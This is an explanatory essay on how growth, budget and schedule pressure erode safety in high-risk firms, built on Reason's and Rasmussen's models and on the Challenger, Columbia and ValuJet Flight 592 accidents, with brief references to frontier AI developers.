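# Commercial growth and safety in firms that develop high-risk technology

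## Safety processes, safety culture and fast-growing firms

Airlines, aircraft makers, nuclear operators and oil refiners all depend on high-risk technology, meaning technology whose failure can kill many people or cause damage far beyond its owner and users. Their customers, budgets and deadlines create production pressure, which is pressure to deliver more or to deliver sooner. Safety researchers and regulators have studied for decades how production pressure affects accident prevention. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have increased their revenues very quickly, and people have more recently begun to ask the same question about them.

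People worry that firms expanding fast or struggling to survive will neglect safety and eventually have a serious accident. This is hard to establish, partly because such accidents are so rare and partly because people use phrases like "safety culture" to mean several different things.

### Why a clean record tells a firm so little

In *Achieving a safe culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1998) distinguishes individual accidents from organisational ones. When a builder falls off a ladder, which is an individual accident, the person who made the mistake is often the one who gets hurt, and the harm goes no further. Organisational accidents, such as reactor explosions and airliner crashes, have many causes involving people at different levels of the company, and can devastate people who had nothing to do with the firm.

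Engineers guard against organisational accidents with layers of defence, such as automatic shutdowns, physical barriers, procedures, drills and trained operators. Reason compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Some holes, such as a pilot's slip, last only a moment. Others, which Reason calls latent conditions, can lie dormant for years, such as a design flaw or a decision not to pay for emergency training. A firm can therefore remove a good deal of protection and see no harm, because the other layers still hold.

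Reason put the fatal accident rate in commercial aviation at about one per million departures, and it had barely changed in 25 years. Suppose the managers of a small airline with 20,000 departures a year cut training and maintenance so deeply that the risk doubles. If accidents occur independently, the airline still has about an 82% chance of going the next five years without a fatal one, compared with about 90% if it had made no cuts. Five years without a fatal accident are therefore almost no evidence that the cuts were safe. An airline five times the size would have slightly better evidence (the chances are 37% with the cuts and 61% without), but it too could easily double its risk and go years without a fatal accident. A young, fast-growing firm is in the worst position because it has the shortest record.

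The savings, meanwhile, appear in the next set of accounts. Reason cites the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who called safety a "dynamic non-event" because preventing accidents takes constant work, but the absence of accidents does not attract attention. In one of Reason's examples, London managers at Barings Bank noticed shortly before its collapse that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office. The group treasurer later admitted there was no excuse for not making the books the top priority, "but there was always something else more pressing".

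Firms with too few accidents to guide their safety work need other evidence, and Reason suggests near misses, minor incidents and regular checks. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) observed that the organisations with the best safety records stay "constantly preoccupied with the possibility of failure".

### One brake test, four terms

Take a town bus company. Every morning, before a bus leaves the depot, a mechanic tests its brakes and signs a sheet. The test is a *safety process*: a required step, such as an inspection, review or sign-off, that exists to find or limit a hazard before it does harm. (Process safety, confusingly, is something else. It is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in industrial plants, as distinct from slips and falls.)

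A *safety management system*, or SMS, is the set of policies and procedures a company uses to manage risk. For example, a company might list worn brakes as a hazard, decide that a daily test controls it well enough, and train its mechanics to do the test. Someone else then compares the test sheets with the repair bills to see whether the test is catching anything. In American aviation, the term is legally defined by the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015), the part of the federal online rulebook that covers airlines and aircraft makers, as a "formal, top-down, organization-wide approach" to managing risk. An SMS has four parts: a safety policy, risk management (finding hazards and controlling them), assurance (checking that the controls work) and promotion (training and communication). The company must name an executive who controls both the money and the staff and is accountable for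 the result. It must also give employees a confidential way to report hazards without fear of reprisal.

*Safety culture* means the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, relays a description of it as how people behave "when no one is watching". For example, a mechanic at a bus depot may find that the brake pedal on the last spare bus feels soft while forty people are waiting at the first stop. The depot's safety culture affects whether she holds the bus and, if she does, whether her manager thanks her or asks why the problem couldn't wait until the evening.

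*Safety climate* is what employees say about safety at a given time, usually in answer to a questionnaire, a method that Dov Zohar pioneered in Israeli factories in 1980. For example, a survey might find that 70% of bus drivers in March agree that "my manager would back me if I kept a bus off the road". Such surveys are inexpensive, but they can mislead. Drivers who fear for their jobs may say they agree when they don't, and drivers who have never seen anyone keep a bus off the road are guessing how their manager would react.

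A company can have documented safety processes that its employees don't follow or understand. A mechanic can sign forty brake-test sheets in the canteen without testing any brakes, and the company's safety management system (SMS) will still contain tidy records. A review of Boeing found a subtler problem. Congress ordered the review after two fatal crashes of the company's 737 MAX, and the US Federal Aviation Administration published the results as the *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The expert panel, which finished in February 2024, conducted more than 250 interviews and read seven employee surveys. It found that Boeing's written SMS procedures reflected international and American frameworks, but that the documents did not help the average employee understand their own role in the system. It also found that Boeing measured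 who had completed SMS training, but not whether they were competent.

Safety paperwork still has some use. Reason distinguishes the culture an organisation *is* (its members' beliefs and attitudes) from the culture it *has* (its practices and controls), and he thinks managers have a much better chance of changing the practices. Adults rarely change their beliefs because someone lectures them, but they may do so after a few years of doing the job properly.

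### Chernobyl and the 1991 definition

The phrase "safety culture" came into use after the Chernobyl accident. In April 1986 staff at the Soviet power station ran a safety test to find out whether a turbine, spinning down after a power failure, could keep the cooling pumps going until the diesel generators started. Other stations had declined to run the test because it meant bypassing the reactor's safety systems. Earlier attempts at Chernobyl with those systems switched on had failed, so this time the plan included switching off the emergency core cooling. When problems arose during the night, the operators disabled one safety system after another in the hope of finishing the test.

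According to Reason, the operators had never learned to be afraid. They had recently won an award for delivering the most electricity to the grid, and Soviet secrecy kept staff at one nuclear station from hearing about accidents at the others. This account puts heavy blame on the operators. A 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, put much more of the blame on the reactor's design and on the failure to warn operators about it. The group kept its diagnosis of a poor safety culture but extended it to the designers and regulators.

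The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) introduced the term "safety culture" in its first report on the Chernobyl accident, in 1986. The term caught on before anyone had agreed what it meant, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which nuclear engineers usually call INSAG-4. The report defines safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at a nuclear plant "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

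The wording is deliberately clumsy because the IAEA advisers wanted it to cover structures as well as attitudes, and managers as well as control-room staff. They also expected everyone in the industry to reply "But this is what we do already", so they added visible signs to look for and questions to ask, such as whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available, and whether there are enough experienced people to do the work "without undue haste or pressure". Several of the requirements address production pressure. They say that a company's safety policy should state that safety overrides production and project schedules if necessary, and that managers should not base bonuses on output alone. At Chernobyl, the award had gone to the team that produced the most kilowatts.

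INSAG-4 is a committee's considered opinion about what good nuclear operators do. It does not test whether plants that fit its description have fewer accidents, or settle what "safety culture" means in other industries. By 2016 the IAEA had widened its definition from nuclear plants to "protection and safety" in general, and ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces that version. *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, acknowledges that there is still no universal definition.

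### Reason's five components

Aviation mostly follows James Reason's 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, which divides safety culture into five components: informed, reporting, just, learning and flexible culture. Boeing, the FAA and NASA have all adopted this list.

In an informed culture, the people who run the system know its current condition, including its human and organisational side. At the bus company, the manager would know that complaints about soft pedals have doubled this month and that they all concern one model of bus. For Reason, an informed culture is almost all of safety culture, and the other components are mostly ways to create it.

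Much of the safety information a firm needs can only come from people reporting their own mistakes, so the firm needs a reporting culture. In such a culture, a driver who nearly ran a red light fills in a short form and hears within a week or so what the company has done about it. Reason took his account of what makes people report from the designers of two successful aviation schemes, one at NASA and one at British Airways. The designers kept reporters' names confidential, made the forms easy to fill in, gave feedback quickly, and separated the office that collected reports from the managers who could punish people.

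Reporting depends in turn on a just culture, in which everyone knows which behaviour deserves punishment and which doesn't. Reason rejects a "no blame" workplace because colleagues know who the reckless ones are and lose respect for managers who let them carry on. He compares three technicians who each miss a crack in an aircraft's fuselage at night. The first uses the work stand and bright lights that the airline requires. The second can't be bothered and walks underneath with a flashlight. The third also uses a flashlight, but only because the stand is broken, there are no strong lights, the shift is short of people and the aircraft is about to leave. The first was unlucky and the second is to blame. The third broke the same rules as the second, but Reason holds the company responsible because it had made the job impossible to do properly. He recommends a substitution test, which asks whether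 someone else with the same training would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, punishment only teaches people to keep quiet.

A company with a learning culture draws the right conclusions from its reports and then changes something. The bus company replaces the faulty brake part across the fleet instead of just filing the forms and reminding drivers to take care. In a flexible culture, authority moves in an emergency to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, and moves back afterwards. The mechanic can stop every bus of that model without first asking the managing director.

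A firm can adopt all five elements of safety culture on paper without much effect. At Boeing, the FAA panel found that most of the employees it interviewed did not clearly understand just culture or reporting culture, and were even less able to point to examples of flexible, learning or informed culture in their daily work.

### Growth, money and competition

People who say that commercial pressure makes firms unsafe may mean that growth weakens safety, that lack of money does, or that competition does.

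Growth can do harm even in a firm with plenty of cash and no rivals. If the bus company wins the contract for the next town and doubles its fleet in a year, it needs twice as many mechanics who can tell a soft pedal from a normal one, and training one may take more than a year. Experienced mechanics spend their mornings teaching, and work stands and lamps run short, so more people end up in the position of Reason's third technician. Inexperience can have other causes, though. The FAA panel found that relevant experience at Boeing was shrinking because senior staff had left or retired during the pandemic.

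Lack of money can also make a firm less safe. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) includes a diagram of a "safety space" between bankruptcy, which results from spending too much on protection, and catastrophe, which eventually results from putting everything into production. A company that is short of cash will be tempted to move towards catastrophe by putting off new brake pads or leaving a vacancy open. ICAO wants managers to watch for catastrophe as carefully as they watch for insolvency. That is sensible advice but hard to follow, because a finance department can usually see insolvency coming months ahead, but there is no equivalent set of accounts for catastrophe.

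Competition can weaken safety even in a firm that is rich and not growing. Reason quotes figures from the psychologist Patrick Hudson for oil exploration, where very low-risk work might return 8% on investment, moderate-risk work 12% and high-risk work 15%. A company whose rivals earn 12% cannot easily settle for 8%, and will sometimes try for 15%. The figures come from an unpublished report and look too round to be measurements, but the argument doesn't depend on their exact values. Rivalry can also weaken safety where there is no market. In the later nineteenth century, Royal Navy captains won promotion by having the shiniest ship, and their crews polished the watertight doors so much that they were no longer watertight.

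The three claims are easy to merge because an airline in a price war may be growing, short of cash and undercutting its rivals in the same year. If one of its aircraft then crashes, nobody can tell from the crash alone which of these contributed. But the remedies differ. A regulator can limit how fast an airline adds aircraft, but that does not help an airline that is running out of money. New capital does help that airline, but if an airline already has more aircraft than its mechanics can maintain, the money may simply pay for faster expansion. If competition is the cause, the rule has to bind every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to the others.

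Chernobyl fits none of the three very well. The station had no shareholders, no competitor selling cheaper electricity and no risk of bankruptcy. The output it had to deliver and the prizes for delivering it were evidently enough to compromise safety.

### The case that growth makes firms safer

Growth also brings in revenue that can pay for the simulators, spare staff and independent internal reviewers that INSAG-4 calls for, all of which are expensive. ICAO points out that new equipment is often more reliable as well as more efficient. A bigger operation also has more near misses to learn from, if people report them.

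A successful firm also has more to lose. ICAO lists lawsuits, lost business, a damaged reputation and higher insurance premiums among the costs of an accident, and Reason thinks few organisations can survive a catastrophic organisational accident. If he is right, shareholders have a strong reason to support the safety department.

Concern for reputation restrains managers only if they believe an accident could happen, and years without one make that hard to believe. The executive who cut the training budget may also have left long before an accident occurs. A company cannot lose more than it owns, but a severe accident can cost the public far more, so even shareholders who understand the risk will want less protection than the firm's neighbours would. The incentive is weakest in a firm close to bankruptcy, which has little left to protect. This reasoning yields a testable prediction that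 a profitable, growing airline should have fewer accidents per flight than a struggling one of the same size.

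## How schedule and budget pressure make unsafe practice look normal

Few managers order their staff to work unsafely. Schedule and budget pressure mostly acts through hundreds of small choices that each save a little time or money, and usually nobody sees what they add up to. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen drew on several decades of research on industrial risk to propose a model of how this happens.

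### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen pictures daily work as movement inside a space with three edges, which mark where the firm goes bankrupt, where the workload becomes more than the staff will bear, and where the work stops being safe.

Written rules never settle every detail of a job, so people keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. But managers push for ways of working that keep the firm from going bankrupt, and staff look for ways to do the job with less effort. Together these pressures move everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation.

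One busy winter, a mechanic at the bus depot starts testing brakes while the bus rolls towards the fuel pump, which saves four minutes. Nothing bad happens, so the others copy her. The next year a manager notices that the buses are ready sooner and schedules the first departures earlier. Now anyone who does the test the old way makes a bus late.

The safety limit is the hardest of the three limits to see because when one layer of defence fails, the others hide the loss. Its position also depends on what other people do. A rushed brake test may do little harm if the workshop replaces brake pads early, but a lot if the workshop has started using them for longer to save money.

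Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies sent overweight loads, and the ferry sometimes carried too many passengers. Operations managers had moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and they pressed for quick departures. People in each department were trying to keep costs down, and none of them could easily see how their choices combined.

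In Reason's Swiss cheese model, an accident happens only when every layer of defence fails at once. Budget pressure makes this more likely because it can weaken all the layers together. Suppose three layers fail independently, each once in 100 times. All three then fail together once in a million times. If budget pressure weakens every layer so that each fails once in ten times, all three fail together once in a thousand times. Joint failure is now a thousand times more likely, although each layer still works 90% of the time.

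Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help much, because people adapt to a margin and use it up. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure, but only while someone keeps them going. He preferred to make the limit visible and let people practise working near it. At the depot, that might mean fitting every brake pad with a gauge that has a red line.

The model is more useful for suggesting where to look for problems than for predicting accidents. It doesn't predict how fast a firm will drift, and Rasmussen supports it with court reports on disasters, where investigators who look for drift are likely to find it. He also lists Chernobyl among the accidents caused by cost pressure in a competitive environment, a description that fits a Soviet power station poorly. The steady accident rate that Reason reported for commercial aviation suggests that regulation and better equipment can offset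 the drift for a long time.

### Why output bonuses draw effort away from safety

Rasmussen assumes that managers push for efficiency. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why this pressure can do damage even when the employer wants both output and quality.

In one model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. An hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. The worker will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage alone. Total pay is αx + β, where x is measured output, α is the bonus rate and β is the fixed wage.

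A worker who gets no bonus for measured output has no reason to favour either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. If there is a bonus, every hour on the unmeasured task costs the worker money, so all the effort goes into the measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay no bonus, even when it can measure the other task well.

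Paying people for output that is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that isn't, as with teachers, builders and factory workers on piece rates. Safety work is hard to measure because severe accidents are too rare to show whether someone is doing the job properly. Suppose a mechanic on a fixed wage spends six hours a day repairing buses, at one bus an hour, and two hours checking brakes. The company then offers her £10 for every bus she repairs, so she stops checking brakes and repairs eight buses a day. If each extra bus earns the company £100, it takes in another £200 a day, pays £80 in bonuses and is £120 better off.

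Suppose that skipping the checks raises the daily chance of a brake accident costing £5 million from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected cost of accidents rises by £250 a day, so even after saving £120 a day on checks, the company is £130 a day worse off on average. But the saving appears in the accounts every week, while an accident happens on average once in 27 years.

A real mechanic probably cares about brakes, so a bonus might change little unless it is large. The two tasks may also overlap, since a mechanic who has to take the wheels off for a repair will see the brake pads anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding one task does less harm, or even some good, when doing that task makes the other easier.

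When the tasks compete, an employer can reduce the bonus, forbid certain shortcuts, or give the two tasks to different people. Paying for signed brake sheets does little to help, because it mainly encourages workers to sign the sheets, whether or not they have checked the brakes.

### How O-ring damage became acceptable

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Each of its two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments, with a pair of rubber seals called O-rings at each joint to keep in the hot gas. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the seals in one joint of the right booster had failed.

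The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the Challenger disaster a "mistake, not misconduct" in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997). Many people had concluded that NASA managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Vaughan disagreed after studying the original records, and traced the mistake back over several years.

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. In 1977 Thiokol, which made the boosters, ran a test in which the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged, but Thiokol did not think the problem was serious. In November 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with an eroded O-ring. As the damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable, according to the Presidential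 Commission. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had found erosion on 14 of 24 flights by January 1986.

*Normalization of deviance* is Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of a departure from safety standards because no disaster has followed. At first, any damage to the O-rings was treated as a warning. Then some damage became acceptable because a second ring backed up the first. Eventually, damage on every flight was acceptable because it matched what the engineers had predicted. Each decision set a precedent for the next and seemed reasonable at the time, even to the Thiokol engineers who later opposed the *Challenger* launch.

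The warnings were also easy to explain away. Engineers would find damage, fix an apparent cause, such as a piece of lint, and then see several flights without damage. Severe damage in January 1985 followed three nights of about 20°F (−7°C) at the launch pad, but it had other possible causes, and nobody expected another such cold spell. Later that year, erosion appeared on every flight. The engineers had adopted a procedure that pushed the rings into place but made erosion more likely, so they took it as a sign that they understood the joint.

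They had weak grounds for trusting the second ring. In December 1982 Marshall's managers formally accepted that the ring would not work as a backup once the joint had bent under pressure. But Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch, testified that the rings had kept contact in tests for the first 170 milliseconds of ignition, which had made him comfortable with flying under normal conditions.

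### The schedule and the burden of proof

Cost had influenced the joint from the start. In 1973 NASA's selection board ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development, but NASA chose it mainly because its bid was the cheapest.

After the Apollo Moon landings, Congress became less willing to fund NASA. According to Vaughan, NASA won approval for the shuttle by promising that it would fly often, carry commercial satellites and largely pay for itself. Funding then depended on keeping to the schedule. After the fourth flight, NASA declared the shuttle "operational", which in practice ended the kind of testing that might have explained the O-ring erosion. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that safety programmes were shrinking while "unrelenting pressure" for more flights was building.

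NASA also had a strict engineering tradition that required numbers, not just a hunch, to support a launch recommendation. This is a good rule for people who want to launch, but NASA also applied it to people who wanted to stop a launch. As a result, engineers with a vague but serious worry could not hold up the schedule to investigate it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), which applies Vaughan's ideas to AI companies, describes this as a reversed burden of proof, in which engineers who had once needed to show that a flight was safe now needed to show that it was unsafe.

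### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for launch time in Florida was about 26°F (−3°C). The previous coldest launch had been at 53°F (12°C). They arranged to present their concerns to NASA that evening. They set this deadline themselves, because NASA would avoid the expense of draining the tank if it cancelled before fuelling began at 12:30 a.m. To meet it, they divided up the charts and did not check them together before the call.

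Thirty-four people joined the teleconference from Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F. But its charts also included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F, and a record of damage at 75°F. Some of the charts came from earlier presentations that had recommended flying. Marshall's managers angrily challenged the analysis. The 53°F limit, if accepted, would apply to every later launch and make a tight schedule much harder to keep.

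Thiokol then asked for a private discussion. The engineers had no new data, and four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, Marshall's managers asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. The engineers did not know that people at the other sites had expected a cancellation, or that Marshall's top decision maker had been making a list of people to call to stop the launch.

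The Presidential Commission focused more on what managers failed to pass on. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-ring damage. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for *Challenger*'s launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers, or that Thiokol's engineers still objected.

Vaughan, however, says that NASA's managers followed every launch rule. Both accounts can be right if the rules allowed a manager to waive a constraint without telling those officials. Vaughan also points out that managers who thought the morning launch was dangerous could have waited for the afternoon, when the forecast was 40 to 50°F. That was still below Thiokol's limit, but the option to wait makes a deliberate gamble less plausible.

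### What 24 safe flights could prove

Before *Challenger*'s last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If every flight has the same independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*)^24. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7%. At 95% confidence, the record was compatible with a loss rate as high as about one flight in nine.

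This is an upper limit, and the real risk was probably much lower. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1.5%. Even that is a high risk for a vehicle meant for routine transport. Yet at that rate, there is about a 70% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. It would take 299 flights without a loss to rule out a 1% risk with the same confidence.

Assuming constant risk makes the record look more reassuring than it was, because none of the 24 flights had launched at a temperature near 26°F. Counting only disasters also ignores most of the evidence. The shuttle returned from all 24 flights, but after 14 of them it had damage that the original design was supposed to prevent.

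### Columbia

After *Challenger*, the official remedies were to fix the technology, replace the responsible managers and tighten the decision rules. Vaughan complained in 1997 that these remedies left out the senior officials who had set the goals and budgets, and warned that another failure was possible.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and punctured its wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, whose report Sedlar and colleagues summarise, found that foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions. NASA originally treated the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, but only months before the disaster it downgraded the problem to an "action item" because it happened so often. In the 2015 edition of her 1996 book *The Challenger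 Launch Decision*, Vaughan sees a similar decision-making process behind the *Challenger* and *Columbia* disasters.

Sedlar and colleagues also describe a 2013 study by Robin Dillon and others, which found that reports of anomalies declined in the years before each disaster. Dillon's team thought it more likely that staff had stopped regarding some faults as anomalies than that engineers were fixing them. The O-rings and the foam, at least, were still causing trouble.

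### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning that their parts can interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A nuclear reactor has both properties, while a bus depot has little of either, since a mechanic can keep a faulty bus off the road. Kroll, Smart and colleagues explain in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that if designers had foreseen the interaction behind such a failure, they would probably have removed it. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. Perrow thought that society should give up nuclear power.

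Researchers who studied high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, were more optimistic. People there do dangerous work every day with very few disasters. *It's time to step it up*, a paper on safety investigations in healthcare, lists some of the researchers' explanations for this. Colleagues have overlapping skills and duties, so one can catch another's mistake. They have time to train and share information, and the organisation makes room for people who see a problem differently.

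Reason agreed with Perrow that complex systems contain more hidden faults, but thought that people who knew a system well could find and monitor them. The sociologist Barry Turner likewise argued that warning signs nearly always appear before a disaster, often over a long period.

The shuttle disasters fit Turner's and Reason's accounts better than Perrow's, because engineers had known about the O-ring damage and the foam loss for years. But the disasters offer little encouragement to the optimists either. NASA had several levels of review and a tradition of tough questioning, and having a second O-ring made damage to the first easier to accept.

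Both views are hard to test. Perrow's "normal" accidents can be very rare, so a few decades without one would not refute him. An aircraft carrier with a clean record may be well run or just lucky. The disagreement affects how a firm should spend its safety budget. If Perrow is right about the firm's technology, more money and better managers may reduce the risk, but past some point the firm can avoid a catastrophe only by not running the system.

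### Normalization of deviance in other industries

Vaughan developed her idea of the normalization of deviance from a single agency. To see how researchers had used it elsewhere, Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for papers on the normalization of deviance or of risk, and included 33 on high-risk industries such as healthcare, oil and gas, and rail. In some hospitals, staff disconnected monitors before patients had fully woken from anaesthesia, to free the operating room sooner. Train drivers under pressure to be punctual had changed how they interpreted signals so that they could go faster. On some routes they saw caution signals all the way, which made the signals much less effective as warnings.

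Production pressure was one of the most common themes and came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Only three of those 14 discussed people getting used to risk, compared with eight of the nine on process industries such as oil and chemicals. The reviewers suggest that medicine's habit of blaming individuals may keep the problem hidden in hospitals.

The review is weaker than Barkett and colleagues suggest when they cite it as consistent evidence from every sector it examined. Of the 33 studies, 21 relied on secondary data, and many of the papers were purely conceptual. One person did all the coding, and the reviewers say their model of how deviance becomes normal is still untested. A search for papers that use the term will also tend to find authors who already think it applies. Many of the case studies start with an accident and work backwards, so they don't show how many other workplaces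 drifted just as far without having one.

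## When a firm outgrows its trained staff and inspectors: ValuJet

The problem at ValuJet Airlines, a low-fare carrier based in Atlanta, was that it was growing about as fast as it could buy aircraft, whereas NASA had been short of money for the shuttle. ValuJet began flying in October 1993 with two DC-9 jets, and by 11 May 1996 it had 52 aircraft. That day, one of its DC-9s caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. The fullest account of the accident is *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes.

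### From two aircraft to 52

ValuJet started with eight flights a day. By March 1994 it had 10 aircraft and 70 daily flights, and by December it had 22 aircraft and 124 daily flights. In October 1995 it agreed to buy 50 new jets, with options on 50 more.

A senior vice president of operations joined ValuJet in June 1994, when it had 13 aircraft. He told investigators that he had expected a smoothly run company but found poor maintenance records and "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth". In his opinion, the head of maintenance quality assurance was "way over his head". Early in 1995 he told ValuJet's president that the rush to put new aircraft into service had strained the system, and they agreed to add no more than 18 to 21 a year. The airline had 22 aircraft, so this limit still allowed it to grow by 80 to 95% in a year. The NTSB's fleet figures suggest that ValuJet exceeded the limit,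 adding about 26 aircraft in 1995.

The vice president gave this account after the crash. He had been responsible for maintenance, so he had some reason to blame growth. But FAA inspectors had reached a similar view before the crash.

ValuJet did only routine checks in its own workshops. It had contracts with 21 outside firms, three of which, including SabreTech in Miami, did heavy maintenance.

### How the oxygen generators reached the hold

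ValuJet bought three MD-80 jets in early 1996 and sent them to SabreTech for modification. Most of the oxygen generators on two of the jets had passed their 12-year service life, so ValuJet told SabreTech to replace all the generators on both.

An oxygen generator is a steel canister that supplies oxygen to passengers' masks when the cabin loses pressure. Pulling on the mask removes a pin, which lets a spring-loaded hammer strike a small explosive charge. The charge starts a chemical reaction that releases oxygen and typically heats the canister to 450–500°F (230–260°C). A safety cap over the charge keeps the hammer from setting it off by accident.

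SabreTech's mechanics removed about 144 generators, roughly 138 of which could still go off. ValuJet's work card required a safety cap on each one. SabreTech had no caps in stock, and nobody fitted any, but two mechanics signed the work cards to certify that the job was complete.

The mechanics were under pressure to finish. SabreTech had agreed to pay ValuJet $2,500 for every day an aircraft was late, and on 26 April it ordered all maintenance staff to work seven days a week until the three jets had left. One of the two mechanics described 12-hour shifts. The other said his lead mechanic had told him to "go out there and sell this job", which he took to mean getting the cards signed. Lateness was easy to measure and immediately cost SabreTech money. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people in these conditions will neglect work that is harder to measure.

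Several people knew about the danger. One of the mechanics who signed had seen generators go off, and the other had worked with them in an earlier job. A SabreTech inspector knew the caps were missing, but said he signed after a lead mechanic assured him that the parts department would deal with it. A ValuJet representative said he had spent about three weeks asking SabreTech to move a box of generators away from the aircraft. The SabreTech managers involved denied that he ever raised it.

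The generators were in five cardboard boxes in SabreTech's shipping area, where no rule required anyone to identify the contents. On 7 or 8 May the director of logistics ordered staff to clear the floor because a potential customer was coming to inspect the site. A stock clerk repacked the boxes with bubble wrap on top and labelled them "aircraft parts". Another clerk, at his request, described the generators on the shipping ticket as empty oxygen canisters.

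On 11 May ValuJet's ramp agents loaded the boxes into the forward hold of Flight 592, along with some aircraft tyres. ValuJet had no authority to carry hazardous cargo, but the NTSB thought the agents and pilots had acted reasonably, given what the ticket said. At least one generator went off during loading or before takeoff. The hold had no smoke detector or extinguisher, and the generators fed the fire with oxygen. The pilots noticed a strange sound about six minutes into the flight, and the aircraft hit the ground less than four minutes later.

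### Newcomers and contract staff

SabreTech's records show that 587 people logged hours on the three MD-80s. Outside labour suppliers employed 442 of them, of whom 157 (36%) held a mechanic's licence, compared with 95 (66%) of SabreTech's own 145 employees. The rules required licences only for the people directly in charge, and SabreTech relied on the suppliers to check everyone else's qualifications. Between January and May 1996, the workforce at the Miami site grew from 497 to 616, and contract workers accounted for 94 of the additional 119.

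The NTSB did not blame the accident on contract labour or missing licences in any of its 47 findings, although these figures look damning. There is better evidence of poor communication. SabreTech spread about 910 hours of oxygen work over 72 people and had no consistent way of telling a new shift what the last one had done. Nobody had taught its employees ValuJet's policy on hazardous cargo.

A fast-growing firm has many newcomers even if it never uses contractors. Suppose headcount grows at a continuous rate *g* and staff leave at a rate *a*, regardless of how long they have worked there. A firm with *N* people today had *N*e^(−*gT*) people *T* years ago, and a fraction e^(−*aT*) of those are still there. The share of today's staff with more than *T* years' service is therefore e^(−*gT*) × e^(−*aT*), or e^(−(*g*+*a*)*T*).

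If a bus company doubles its staff every year, *g* is ln 2, or about 0.69. If nobody leaves, the share of staff with more than two years' service is e^(−1.39), or a quarter. If the company had 100 people two years ago, it has 400 now, and each of the original staff has three newcomers to help. If people also leave at a rate of 10% a year, the share drops to about 20%. If the company grew by 5% a year with the same departure rate, the share would be about 74%.

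ValuJet's fleet grew from 22 to 52 aircraft in the 17 months before the crash. If its staff grew in proportion and nobody left, only about 42% of employees at the time of the crash had been there for all 17 months.

The formula counts only service with the firm, so a pilot with 20 years at another airline counts as a beginner. It leaves out contractors, who did all of ValuJet's heavy maintenance. It also assumes that new and long-serving staff are equally likely to leave. If most of those who leave are recent recruits, the firm keeps more of its experienced staff than the formula suggests. The formula also doesn't measure how much harm inexperience does. Having handled oxygen generators in an earlier job did not stop one mechanic from signing the card.

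### How the regulator fell behind

ValuJet also outgrew its inspectors. In late 1995 it was training about 40 pilots a month, and the FAA's principal operations inspector for the airline had one assistant, who spent almost all his time on flight checks. The manager of the FAA's Atlanta office asked for more inspectors. His superiors refused because a staffing model, which did not factor in how fast an airline was growing, suggested that the office might already have too many inspectors in some areas.

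The FAA carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet before the crash, but the principal inspectors for ValuJet's maintenance never completed one at SabreTech. One of them tried in January 1996 but left after a few hours to deal with another contractor. SabreTech had its own FAA inspector, who was also responsible for 30 other organisations.

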